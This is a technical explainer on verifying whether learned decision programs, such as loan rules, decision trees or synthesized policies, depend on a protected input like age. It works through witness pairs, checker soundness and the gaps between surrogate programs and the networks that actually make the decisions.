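# Verifying whether a learned decision program relies on a given input factor

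## What does it mean for a decision program to rely on an input?

A decision program is a learned model with explicit logic that maps facts about a case to a decision. It can be a decision tree, a list of if-then rules, or ordinary code. A learning algorithm produces it from past cases, or a language model writes it. The facts are the program's inputs. For a loan, they might include the applicant's credit score, income and age, and the output might be a yes or a no, or a number such as an interest rate. Lenders, employers and public offices can run such a program on thousands of people, and anyone answerable for the results will eventually want to know whether a particular input, called the factor here, influences them. The factor is often age, sex, religion or ethnicity, because the law or the organisation's policy forbids decisions on those grounds.

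Whether a decision program relies on an input can be hard to determine even when its rules are open to inspection. Much of the difficulty is that "rely" covers several questions, which can have different answers even for a three-line program.

### Two loan programs

Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, work with toy loan programs that are small enough to check by hand. Two of them, slightly rewritten, take an age group, numbered from 0 (youngest) to 9 (oldest), and a credit score from 1 to 10. The mixed program combines the two inputs:

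```
if score >= 8: approve
else if score >= 6 and group < 6: approve
else: refuse
```

The score-only program leaves age out:

```
if score >= 8: approve
else: refuse
```

There are ten groups and ten scores, so each program has 100 possible inputs. The mixed program treats them as follows:

| Score | Groups 0 to 5 | Groups 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | approve | approve |
| 6 or 7 | approve | refuse |
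| 1 to 5 | refuse | refuse |

The program approves 42 of the 100 inputs, while the score-only program approves 30. The twelve extra approvals all go to younger applicants with a score of 6 or 7. A lender might defend the rule on the grounds that an older borrower has less time to repay before retirement, and a court might or might not accept that defence. But whether the program uses age is a separate question from whether it may, and has to be settled first.

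### Five questions behind one word

Someone who asks whether a program relies on a factor could mean any of these:

1. Does the code mention the factor?
2. Can the factor ever change the output?
3. Did the factor matter in this particular decision?
4. How much does the factor matter across all decisions?
5. Does the factor act through other inputs?

The age group appears in the mixed loan program, and changing it can change the program's output. For example, at a score of 6, group 5 gets the loan and group 6 does not. The age group does not appear in the score-only loan program, and changing it never changes that program's output.

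Both programs mention only inputs that influence their decisions, but a program can also mention an input that has no influence. Consider a program that first tests whether the group is at least 6, then approves scores of 8 and above whether or not it is. The program evaluates the test, but the group never changes the decision.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, give a case that is harder to spot. Their model is a logical formula over five yes-or-no inputs that accepts a case only if four conditions all hold. Two of the conditions are "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x5 is true" and "x1 is false, or x2 is false, or x5 is true". Either value of x1 satisfies one of these and reduces the other to "x2 is false, or x5 is true", so the pair is equivalent to that shorter condition. Since x1 appears nowhere else in the formula, it never affects the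 result, even though a search for it would find it twice.

The inference in the other direction is safer. If neither the program nor any function or file it calls reads the factor, then changing the factor alone cannot change the output.

The remaining three questions need further tools. An applicant with a score of 9 gets a loan from the mixed program at any age, so the program's use of age made no difference to that approval. For larger programs, researchers answer the question about a single decision with sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of input values that fix the decision whatever the other inputs are. How much an input matters is a separate question. In the mixed program the group matters only at scores 6 and 7, so its impact depends on how many applicants have those scores. Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024) write that existing formal methods address only whether a program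 uses an input, and they set out to distinguish inputs with a large impact from those with a small one.

A factor can also act through other inputs, and the program's text may give no hint of this. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) describes a hiring program that reads an applicant's college ranking and years of experience but not ethnicity. In the paper's invented population, members of the protected group attend colleges ranked five places lower on average, so the ranking is a proxy that carries information about ethnicity into the decision.

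### Dependence and witness pairs

Of the five questions, the one about whether the factor can *ever* change the output has the cleanest definition. Write P(g, u) for the output of program P when the factor has the value g and all the other inputs together have the values u. The admissible inputs are the combinations (g, u) that count as possible cases. Then:

> P depends on the factor if there are admissible inputs (g1, u) and (g2, u) with P(g1, u) ≠ P(g2, u).

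A witness pair is two inputs that differ only in the factor and receive different outputs. For the mixed program, (5, 6) and (6, 6) are a witness pair because the program approves group 5 with score 6 but refuses group 6 with the same score. There are 48 such pairs, 24 at score 6 and 24 at score 7, since each of the six younger groups can pair with each of the four older ones. One pair is enough to show that the program relies on the factor. If no witness pair exists, the program has the property that computer scientists call noninterference. Establishing noninterference requires ruling out every pair, which is much more work than presenting one.

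The definition assumes that the same input always gives the same output. Teuber and Beckert note that it also covers programs that draw random numbers, if the random draw is treated as one of the inputs u.

Researchers working on quite different problems arrived at nearly the same definition, which is reassuring. Teuber and Beckert take theirs from computer security, where the factor is a secret, such as a password, that someone could learn about from the output. Capdevielle and Cifuentes, who work on explaining classifiers, call an input "useful" if changing it alone changes the class of at least one case. In program analysis, *Abstract Semantic Dependency* (Cousot, 2019) starts from the observation that a function depends on a parameter exactly when changing only that parameter changes the result.

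Cousot concludes that dependence concerns at least two runs of the program, the original and the modified one, so a record of a single run can't show it. Suppose a bank's log contains the line "group 5, score 6, approved". The mixed program would produce that line, but so would a program that ignores age and approves every score of 6 or more. Telling them apart requires finding out what would have happened to the same applicant in another group.

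A program can depend on gender even if it approves both genders at the same rate. Teuber and Beckert describe a loan program that grants only small loans to one gender and only large loans to the other. If requested amounts are evenly spread and the cut-off lies in the middle, the program approves both genders equally often. Yet for a fixed amount, the decision changes with gender. A witness pair can show this dependence because it compares the decisions for one applicant when a single fact changes, while approval rates describe only groups as a whole.

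### Which output?

A program may produce more than one thing, and the factor may affect some of them and not others. Suppose the mixed program worked with points:

```
if group >= 6: points = score - 2
else: points = score
if points >= 6: approve
else: refuse
```

Its decisions are the same as before for all 100 inputs. The points differ between group 5 and group 6 at all ten scores, but the decisions differ only at scores 6 and 7. An auditor who examines the points will therefore report a wider influence than one who examines the decisions. If the bank later uses the points to set an interest rate, the first auditor's finding is the one that matters for applicants with high scores.

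Whether a program relies on an input can depend on which output is considered. For example, the German government publishes a Java program of about 1,500 lines, written by hand rather than learned, that computes the wage tax employers must withhold. The program also computes church tax, for which it needs the employee's religious affiliation as an input. A programming error could let religion affect the wage tax as well, but Teuber and Beckert analysed the versions for 2015 to 2023 and showed that it does not.

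Whether a program relies on an input can also depend on whether declining to decide counts as an output. Suppose the mixed program sends older applicants with a score of 6 or 7 to a loan officer instead of refusing them. If only approvals and refusals count as outputs, there is no witness pair, because no two applicants who differ only in age get opposite automatic answers. If referrals count too, (5, 6) and (6, 6) are a witness pair again. Cousot discusses this choice, which he calls empty observations, along with the related case of a program whose running time varies with the input although its result does not. Security researchers often treat a missing output as something an observer can learn from, while designers of compilers (the tools that translate code for a machine) usually don't. Cousot follows the compiler designers and admits that the choice is arbitrary. Leaving referrals out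 seems hard to justify for decisions about people, since an applicant who has to wait for an officer has been treated differently.

### Which inputs?

Whether a program depends on an input can also change with the set of admissible inputs. If the bank screens out everyone with a score below 8 before the mixed program runs, no witness pair remains, so the program does not depend on age for the inputs it will receive. If the bank later drops the screening, the program depends on age again, even though its code hasn't changed.

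In program verification, a precondition is a condition on the inputs. Albarghouthi and colleagues give the example of a rule that no input describes a person who is both a woman and a priest. Without rules that exclude impossible people, a checker may report a witness pair in which one input describes someone who can't exist, and the dependence that pair proves will never affect a real applicant.

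Rules that link the factor to other inputs can also do less obvious harm by hiding a program's dependence on the factor. For example, suppose the loan data has a third input, a flag for applicants near retirement that is true exactly when the age group is 6 or higher. The mixed program ignores this flag. A precondition that requires consistent records now admits group 5 only with the flag off and group 6 only with the flag on. Any two admissible inputs with the same score and flag are therefore on the same side of the age boundary, where the program treats them alike, so no witness pair exists. Under the definition, the program does not depend on age, even though it refuses older applicants whom it would have approved if they were younger.

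We can fix this by treating the group and the flag as one factor and varying both at once. Capdevielle and Cifuentes avoid the problem by giving each input its own range of values and counting every combination as possible, but this again includes people who could not exist. Neither convention is right for every purpose, so a claim of independence means little unless it specifies which inputs are admissible.

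### What explicit logic contributes

These definitions are not limited to trees and rules. Albarghouthi and colleagues point out that a neural network can also be written as a program made of assignments, arithmetic and conditionals, and the definition of dependence applies to it unchanged. But dependence is easier to examine in a program written as explicit trees or rules. The mixed program has an input named "group", tests it in one visible place, and returns a result with a plain meaning. It compares the group only with 6 and the score only with 6 and 8, so two ranges of groups and three ranges of scores give six cases that cover all 100 inputs. In a typical neural network, the group's value enters a long series of sums with the other inputs, and no line of the computation corresponds to a rule about age.

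Someone can read every rule in a program and still not know what the rules do in combination. In Cousot's two-line example, the first line sets y to x, and the second sets y to y minus x. Each line alone makes y depend on x, but together they always leave y at zero, whatever x is. A human reader can easily see this in two lines, but the same kind of cancellation can spread over hundreds. The German tax program reuses many of its intermediate variables, and it has 35 inputs, 21 of which can be any integer, so trying all the combinations is infeasible.

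People therefore use checkers, which are methods or tools that examine a program and either certify that it is independent of the factor or decline to. A checker is sound if it certifies only programs that are independent of the factor, and complete if it certifies all such programs.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A checker that never certifies anything is sound, and one that certifies everything is complete. More useful checkers also tend to have only one of the two properties. One such checker searches the code for any use of the factor and certifies the program only if it finds none. It is sound as long as the search covers everything the program calls, but it is incomplete because it rejects the program that tests the group and then does the same thing in both branches. Another checker tries a thousand pairs of applicants and certifies the program if none is a witness pair.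 It is complete because it always certifies a truly independent program, but it is unsound because it may also certify a program whose only witness pairs were not among the thousand.

For either loan program, running all 100 inputs gives a checker that is both sound and complete. Rice's theorem, a classical result on the limits of computation, implies that no method can be both for every program in a general-purpose language, and Cousot concludes that an analysis must approximate. His own analysis reports too many dependences rather than too few. On the two-line example, it reports that y depends on x unless it is combined with a second analysis that tracks values. Someone has to spend an hour with the code to resolve a false alarm of that kind, whereas the opposite error puts a program that depends on the factor into use with a certificate that it does not.

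## How are decision programs learned, and does checking one cover the system that decides?

The two loan programs above are short enough to write by hand. To learn a program instead, a computer tries many programs in some language and keeps the one that scores best. Computer scientists call this kind of search program synthesis. The language can be a general-purpose language such as Python, or a small one designed for the task, with a grammar that lists everything a program may contain.

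Suppose a bank allows only programs of this form, where a, b and c are numbers to be found:

```
if score >= a: approve
else if score >= b and group < c: approve
else: refuse
```

With ten possible values for each number there are 1,000 such programs, and a computer can try them all. If the grammar allows a second line like the middle one, with two numbers of its own, there are 100,000 programs, and each further line multiplies the total by 100. Searches in richer languages therefore need guidance.

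They also need a way to score a program. The score can measure how well the program agrees with past decisions, how much reward it earns when it runs, or how closely it imitates a teacher, usually a trained neural network. The choice of measure affects whether the learned program uses the factor. If the bank's loan officers used to refuse older applicants with scores of 6 and 7, a search for the program that best agrees with their decisions will return a = 8, b = 6 and c = 6, the mixed program.

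Much of the research comes from reinforcement learning, where a system acts repeatedly in an environment such as a game or a driving simulator and learns from the rewards. Researchers call the rule that picks each action a policy. A policy's inputs are typically sensor readings rather than facts about applicants, but it can depend on a sensor just as a loan program can depend on age.

### Imitating a trained network

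Programs are hard to improve in small steps because a small edit can completely change a program's behaviour. Neural networks have this problem less, so one approach is to train a network first and then look for a program that behaves like it. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) did this for a simulated racing car in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. In their framework, PIRL, the user supplies a sketch, a grammar that fixes the general shape of the program. For the car, the sketch allowed programs that switch between standard control formulas, and left open the numbers in the formulas and the conditions for switching.

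Their search algorithm, NDPS, works as follows:

1. Let the trained network drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. List short programs that fit the sketch, tune their numbers to imitate those actions, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
3. Let the current program drive a lap, and record what the network would have done at each point.
4. Search similar programs for the one closest to the network's actions on the enlarged record. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

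Step 3 is there because an imperfect program gets into situations that the network never would, such as heading for a wall. When Verma and colleagues left that step out, the search failed to find, within twelve hours, a program that could complete the race. The search also failed without the sketch.

The car has 29 sensors, but the program NDPS found for acceleration uses only two, the car's position across the track and its engine speed. Anyone can read the program and confirm that the other 27 cannot affect acceleration through it. Steering has a separate program, so this finding applies only to acceleration. The program was slower than its teacher network, with an average lap of 61.56 seconds against 54.27 on the easier track and 158.87 against 109.66 on the harder one. But on four tracks that neither had trained on, the program finished every race, while the network crashed in all of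 them.

A later algorithm, PROPEL, adjusts the teacher network as well as the program. According to *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), PROPEL trains the network to stay fairly close to what the program language can express.

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) extracted decision trees instead. Their method, VIPER, uses the same loop of running the current program and getting corrections from the teacher. The loop comes from an older algorithm called DAgger. VIPER adds a weight for each situation, based on how much reward the worst available action would lose there. Situations where a mistake would lose a lot of reward therefore appear often in the training data, while those where the choice of action matters little rarely appear.

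This keeps the trees small. On the video game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger's needed 7,967. A three-node tree could balance a pole on a moving cart, but controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757 nodes, and that tree scored slightly lower than the network (4,014 against 4,189). *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires. A person can trace any single decision through a deep tree, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can work through the whole computation by hand.

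Because of this weighting, the tree can omit a factor that the network uses. Suppose a lending network refuses some older applicants because of their age, and their loans would have made almost no difference to the bank's profit. The bank loses very little reward if the tree gets those cases wrong, so VIPER will rarely train on them, and the tree may never learn the age rule even though the network still applies it.

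### Reading a program out of the network

NDPS and VIPER treat the teacher as a black box. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) instead describes MIPS, a method for extracting a program from a network's internal state. MIPS first trains the smallest recurrent network it can find that solves a task perfectly on test data. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS simplifies the network's weights and then checks whether the hidden states fall into a few tight clusters or onto a regular grid.

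A network that adds two binary numbers had four clusters, which correspond to two bits, the digit to output and the digit to carry. Once each cluster has a label, the network is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a table for moving between them. MIPS then looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and writes them into a Python template.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so in each of MIPS's 30 failures, the network had a working algorithm that MIPS could not extract. The tasks were also small and exact, with inputs of one or two lists of integers. The systems from 2025 and 2026 described next search for programs without examining a network's internals.

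### Searching without a teacher

*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies program search to job shop scheduling, the problem of deciding which job each machine in a workshop should take next so that all the work finishes as early as possible. Its system, ProRL, learns a program that picks one of five traditional rules of thumb at each step, based on five ratios that describe the state of the shop, such as the share of machines that are free.

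ProRL alternates between two searches. The outer one takes the best program so far, removes a random part and fills the gap with something else that the grammar permits. The inner one tunes the numbers in each new program by Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results so far to choose which values to try next. One of the resulting programs, with the names changed for readability, is this:

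```
if 1.00 + 0.79*load - 0.84*free + 1.20*ready
        - 0.84*spread - 1.84*gap > 0:
    take the job with the most work left
else if -1.11 - 0.24*load + 1.66*free + 1.35*ready
        - 1.98*spread + 1.46*gap > 0:
    take the job with the fewest operations left
else: take the job with the shortest next operation
```

It is easy to check whether this program depends on the share of free machines. With gap at 0.7, the other three ratios at 0.5, and 20% of machines free, the first sum is 0.119 and the program picks the job with the most work left. If 60% are free instead, the first sum falls to −0.217, the second is 0.473, and the program picks the job with the fewest operations left. These two states are a witness pair, provided that a real workshop can be in both.

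The programs can be at most four levels deep. On the largest problems in one standard collection, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were 1.02% longer than the best known ones. Schedules from a neural network choosing among the same five rules were 7.06% longer, and those from a conventional solver given an hour were 3.90% longer. On the collection's smallest problems, the solver was nearly perfect, while ProRL's schedules were 9.14% longer than the best known ones. Hu and colleagues describe such programs as easier to verify than networks, but their appendix on policy verification contains a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions and no proof, so the advantage is still only potential.

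Trying programs one by one wastes much of the information from each trial. π-PRL, an earlier method that *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) builds on, avoids this by training a weighted mixture of many programs at once. It gives each candidate a probability and turns each yes-or-no test into a smooth value between 0 and 1, so that the gradient methods used for neural networks can adjust everything together. At the end, π-PRL keeps the most probable program and discards the rest.

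That last step can change what the system depends on. Suppose training ends with a weight of 0.6 on the score-only program and 0.4 on the mixed program. An applicant in age group 5 with a score of 6 then has a 40% chance of approval, while an applicant in age group 6 with the same score has no chance. The mixture therefore depends on age, but the score-only program that π-PRL would extract from it does not.

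It can also ruin performance. DiPRL reduces the damage by adding a penalty on the entropy of the mixture, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the weight of each candidate. Entropy is high when the weight is spread out and zero when one candidate has all of it. Hu and colleagues show that the discarded weight is never more than H, so a mixture that training has driven to low entropy loses little when only one program remains. Their average rewards over three runs, where higher is better, include the following:

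| Task | π-PRL mixture | π-PRL program as extracted | π-PRL program after more training | DiPRL program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (a grid puzzle) | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle (a running robot) | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 | −780 |
| Ant CrossMaze (a four-legged robot) | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 | −657 |

The network did badly on the two robot tasks, which are known to be difficult for its training method, so the table doesn't show that programs beat networks in general. The network scored 283 points to DiPRL's 260 on a simulated moon landing.

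DiPRL's programs consist only of if-then-else tests on weighted sums of the inputs, nested at most six levels deep. The pole-balancing program has a single test with five numbers and gets the maximum score. But the language has no loops and no way to refer to earlier events, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DiPRL may produce a readable but inferior program when a task needs either. A lender could not express a rule like "refuse after three missed payments in a row" unless someone had already computed the count and supplied it as an input.

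In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) use a richer language, Karel, a teaching language with loops in which a program moves a robot around a grid. They treat writing a program as a game where each move applies one grammar rule and the reward comes when the finished program runs. A model trained on 50,000 existing programs matched or beat LEAPS, a 2021 system, on five of six tasks. It tried 28 to 63 different programs per task, compared with 295 to 30,278 for LEAPS.

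### Language models that write the program

A language model can propose code without any special grammar, but it may write a sensible control rule with badly chosen constants, which makes the rule score poorly. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates writing the code from tuning its numbers. A model with 7 billion parameters receives a description of the task and two of the best programs so far, and writes new Python functions. The system then replaces every number in the code, usually fewer than 20, with a placeholder, and an optimiser tries out values in simulation. The best programs go into a database that is used to build the next prompts.

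Tuning raised the reward on all five tasks, including from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum and from 33.8 to 152.5 for a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1.

Because of this division of work, the structure of the code alone doesn't show whether the program relies on a factor. For example, the rule "approve if score − w × group is at least 6" is independent of age if the optimiser sets w to 0. If it sets w to 0.1, an applicant with a score of 6 gets the loan in group 0 but not in group 1. A check done before tuning would therefore have to be repeated afterwards. Free-form Python also lets the model add a test on age that nobody asked for, which the next section discusses.

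### When the checked program does not make the decisions

NDPS, VIPER and MIPS all produce surrogate programs, which imitate another model. An organisation can use the surrogate to make decisions, or it can use the original network and keep the surrogate for explaining or auditing it. A proof about the surrogate applies to the actual decisions only if the surrogate makes them.

Suppose a bank's network agrees with the score-only program on 99 of the 100 possible inputs. The network refuses applicants in group 9 with a score of 8, while the program approves them. The program is independent of age, and a sound checker could certify that. But the network has nine witness pairs, because it approves applicants with a score of 8 in each of the other nine groups. Agreement on 99% of inputs also doesn't guarantee agreement on 99% of applicants. If the bank mostly serves older people with good scores,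 many of its customers may be in group 9 with a score of 8.

More generally, a program that is independent of the factor treats both applicants in any witness pair of the network alike, so it must disagree with the network on at least one of them. If such a program agreed with the network on every admissible input, the network would therefore have no witness pairs, but agreement on every past applicant is not enough to show this. In the example, if nobody in group 9 with a score of 8 has ever applied, the measured agreement is 100%, but the network will still refuse the first such applicant because of age.

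A high rate of agreement with the teacher does not guarantee good performance either. Bastani and colleagues construct an example with two very simple imitators and a horizon of 300 steps. One imitator departs from the teacher only at the single step that leads to the reward, so it earns nothing. The other disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but earns more than 299 of a possible 300 points.

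An extracted program can also have a fault that the original network does not. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in simulation. An SMT solver, a tool that finds values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist, then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, although Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot know whether it fails from others. They repaired the tree and proved that the new version never loses, but that proof does not cover the network.

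The racing experiments suggest that a program and the network it learned from can use the same inputs differently. Verma and colleagues randomly dropped readings, with a probability of 50%, from the two sensors their program relies on. On the harder track, the program drove 1,477 metres before crashing, while the network drove 71 metres. The program had learned to imitate the network's actions on ordinary laps without becoming as sensitive to missing readings.

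One solution is to prove that the program and the network agree on every admissible input. This is a much stronger claim than a perfect test result. MIPS, for example, counts a task as solved when the Python program gets every test case right, which doesn't establish that it is right on untested inputs. Proving equivalence requires analysing the network itself, which people extract programs largely to avoid. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs at a given point in Pong could shift without changing the action. This took under 3 seconds per point for their decision tree. For a comparable network, a verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four points and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Those timings date from 2018 and the tools have had years to improve, but the network is still harder to analyse.

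The other option is to deploy the program itself. The organisation then accepts any loss in performance, such as the seven seconds a lap on the easier track, but the program it checks is the one that makes the decisions. It must check the exact version that runs, after any extraction of one program from a mixture and any tuning of constants.

### Programs with neural parts

A system that uses a learned program may still contain a neural network. VIPER's Pong tree reads numbers such as the ball's position and speed, which must be computed from the screen image. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports that recent work often assumes a neural network for this step. The program itself can also contain neural networks. Hu and colleagues mention an extension of π-PRL that replaces the weighted sums in its tests with recurrent networks.

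When a neural network supplies an input to an explicit program, a proof about the program treats the network's output as fixed. Suppose a lender's network reads applicants' letters and produces a reliability rating, which a short program combines with the credit score. The program has no access to age, so age makes no difference for a fixed rating and score. But if the letters mention age, the network may give a lower rating because of it. Changing the age in a letter and recomputing the rating could then change the decision.

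To cover the whole system, a checker has to treat the network as part of the program and the letter as its input, which brings back the difficulty of analysing networks. The network is easy to check if it never receives the factor or anything computed from it, because it cannot pass on a change in the factor, whatever goes on inside it.

### Leaving the factor out

One can set up the search so that every program it could return is independent of the factor, instead of checking a program after learning it. The simplest method is to remove the factor from the language the programs are written in. In Verma and colleagues' sketch, each test is a weighted sum of sensor readings. If the grammar omits one sensor, no program in the language can read it. When a language model writes the program in Python, there is no grammar to restrict, but the organisation can withhold the factor from the function's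 inputs and block other routes to it, such as files and shared variables.

The guarantee depends on what the remaining words in the language mean. ProRL's language deliberately leaves out raw facts such as the duration of each job, but its "gap" ratio, described above, depends on the processing times of the unscheduled operations. Changing one operation's duration can therefore change the ratio, and with it the program's choice, even though no program in the language refers to durations directly.

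The second method keeps the factor in the language and adds a constraint to the search. This is useful when the program legitimately needs the factor for another output, as the German tax program needs religion for church tax. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes counterexample-guided synthesis as one way to find a program that fits a sketch, and the same idea works here. The search proposes a program, and a checker looks for a witness pair. If the search proposes the mixed program, the checker might return groups 5 and 6 with a score of 6, and the next proposal must treat those two applicants alike. The search might then move the age limit up by one group, in which case the checker will return groups 6 and 7. This continues until the checker proves that no witness pair remains, so the guarantee depends on the checker being correct.

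Both methods can reduce accuracy. Suppose the goal is to reproduce past decisions that followed the mixed program, with all 100 inputs equally common. A program that is independent of age must treat all applicants with the same score alike. At scores 6 and 7, it does best by approving everyone, which is wrong for the four older groups at each score, so its accuracy can be at most 92%. Whether this counts as a loss depends on what one thinks of the past decisions, since the eight "errors" are loans to older applicants whom the old rule refused.

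Measurements of how much a narrower language reduces performance on real tasks are harder to find. Verma and colleagues tested a different restriction, a sketch without if-statements. It made almost no difference on the easier track (61.60 seconds a lap against 61.56) but added about six seconds on the harder one. The effect evidently varies with the task, and a lender can't use these figures to predict how much performance it would lose by leaving out age.

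A small loss of accuracy from leaving out age is not necessarily a good sign either. If the loan data also contains the flag for applicants near retirement, a search in a language without age can find a program that uses the flag to refuse exactly the same older applicants. Accuracy then returns to 100%, and the program makes the same decisions as the mixed program.

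## What can be learned by reading the code or running it on altered inputs?

Once an organisation has the exact program that makes its decisions, someone can easily read it to look for the factor, or run it twice on the same case with only the factor changed and compare the outputs. Reading can prove independence if the factor has no way into the program, and one pair of runs with different outputs proves dependence. Often, though, the factor appears in the code but no test shows any difference, so neither check is conclusive.

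### Looking for the factor in the code

Searching the code for the factor's name is not enough to show that the program never receives it. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, asked language models to write functions that take a whole person record as their only parameter. The first line of such a function doesn't name gender or religion, but the function can read both from the record. Similarly, a program that uses "every column except the outcome" will use an age column without containing the word "age".

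It is safer to remove the factor from each record before the program receives it, in live use as well as in tests, but the program may crash if a rarely used line reads the missing value.

Finding the factor in the code proves much less. The five-input formula of Capdevielle and Cifuentes, in which x1 appears twice without effect, shows what a reader is up against. Each of its four conditions fails for exactly one combination of the inputs it mentions, so we can rewrite the formula as four reasons to refuse:

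```
if not x1 and x2 and not x5: refuse
if not x2 and not x3 and not x4: refuse
if x2 and not x4 and x5: refuse
if x1 and x2 and not x5: refuse
otherwise: approve
```

The first and last rules together cancel any effect of x1, so a reader who stops after the first will report a dependence that doesn't exist. If a programmer later deletes the first rule, the decision will depend on x1. When x2 and x4 are true and x5 is false, the program will then approve the case if x1 is false and refuse it if x1 is true.

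A more systematic way to read the code is to fix the input at each of its values and simplify the program. With x1 true, the first rule can never apply and the last shortens to "if x2 and not x5: refuse". With x1 false, the last rule can never apply and the first shortens to the same rule. Both versions of the program now contain the same three rules, so x1 has no effect. The comparison is easy here because the simplified rules match word for word. Two versions can also look different and still behave identically, but showing this requires a proof.

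Learned programs can contain unintended splits that don't affect the decision. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted decision trees from trained networks and had to remove splits that lead to the same action on both sides. They suspect that these arise because the extraction method does not penalise unnecessary splits. Their clean-up merges two neighbouring leaves whenever both give the same action, and repeats this up the tree. This never changes a decision, so if it removes every split on the factor, the original tree's decisions did not depend on that factor.

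However, the clean-up catches only the simplest cases. The earlier program approves scores of 8 and above whichever way its age test comes out, but the clean-up would not remove that useless test. Each side of the test has one leaf that approves and one that refuses, so there is nothing to merge.

### How well do people read programs?

Ringer and Tokic's trees started with up to 1,024 leaves, far too many for most readers. Their most successful pruning method counts how often the policy visits each part of the tree, removes the least visited parts and runs the policy again. It keeps the change only if the reward has not fallen too far. In one version of the simulated moon landing, the full tree earned 89.8% of the teacher network's reward, and a tree with 32 leaves still earned 78.4%. The reward rose and fell between those sizes, with a tree of 126 leaves earning only 62.1%, but the rewards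 varied so widely that this may be chance.

This kind of pruning can also remove a dependence. If age matters only in a branch that few cases reach, the method is likely to try deleting that branch early. The smaller tree may then not depend on age, even though the larger one does.

Ringer and Tokic used the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability. They did not test whether people understand the smaller trees, but they called for user studies. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) explains that researchers often rely on stand-ins because user studies require time, money and ethical review. It proposes measuring a program's running time and memory use instead. It also cites Lipton's argument that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network.

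The existing controlled studies are mostly older, and they disagree about how a model's size affects people's understanding of it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews some of them. Piltaver and colleagues found in 2016 that the complexity of a decision tree was clearly related to how well people could interpret it. But in a study with 100 students, larger models did not reduce understanding and may have improved it, because they gave more steps and facts for each decision. Medical experts in a 1993 study rejected some learned rules for being too short.

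How a program is written also seems to affect how well people can read it. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reports that Lage and colleagues found that rule size and repeated terms can affect readers' speed, accuracy and confidence. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 undergraduates made predictions using models from five rule-learning methods, and were least accurate with the only method that joins its rules with "else if". The suggested reason is that such rules have an order. In the mixed loan program, for example, "score >= 6 and group < 6" seems to cover all scores from 6 upwards, but it decides only scores of 6 and 7 because an earlier line has already approved the rest.

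Results like these may overstate how well the average reader would do. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) recruited 100 participants for each experiment but excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 88 and 73 people in the two experiments on the size of explanations. The accuracy figures therefore cover only people who could already do the task. They may be a fair guide to how professional auditors would perform, but not to how members of the public would.

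*ReShap* (2026) shows another limit. Its 50 participants received a decision tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man and worked out which action it would choose in four situations. The tree tests numbered features computed by a neural network, for example by checking whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A participant can follow every step correctly without knowing what feature 13 represents in the game, and so without learning whether the tree relies on, say, a ghost's position.

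Working out the output for one case is also much easier than deciding whether an input can ever change the output. Following one case through a balanced tree with 32 leaves takes only five tests. The two cases in a witness pair end in different leaves, so to show that an input never matters, a reader would have to rule out every pair of leaves that give different decisions. A tree with 32 leaves has 496 pairs of leaves in total, and one with 1,024 leaves has 523,776. There seem to be no studies that test people on this harder task.

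### Letting a machine do the reading

Language models can read more code than people can. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to identify which inputs influence the prediction in thousands of pieces of generated code. It was right 98% of the time on 126 pieces of code that one of the researchers had annotated by hand, marking only the inputs that influenced the decision. Despite this overall accuracy, the model could still fail often on a rare and difficult kind of program, such as the one with x1 above.

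Bui and colleagues also tested nine models as auditors by asking them whether each of 560 pieces of code used a sensitive attribute. Half did. The models' accuracy on simple if-statements and on longer machine-learning code differed by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. But the researchers had produced the half without sensitive attributes by leaving all such attributes out of the instructions. A model could therefore do very well just by looking for words like "race", so the test does not show whether it can distinguish code that only mentions an attribute from code whose output is influenced by it.

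A simpler automated check searches the code for a fixed pattern. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a scanner that finds where the code tests a sensitive attribute and then changes the applicant's score, and compares the points each group receives. The researchers preferred this to running the code because test cases may not reach every relevant branch.

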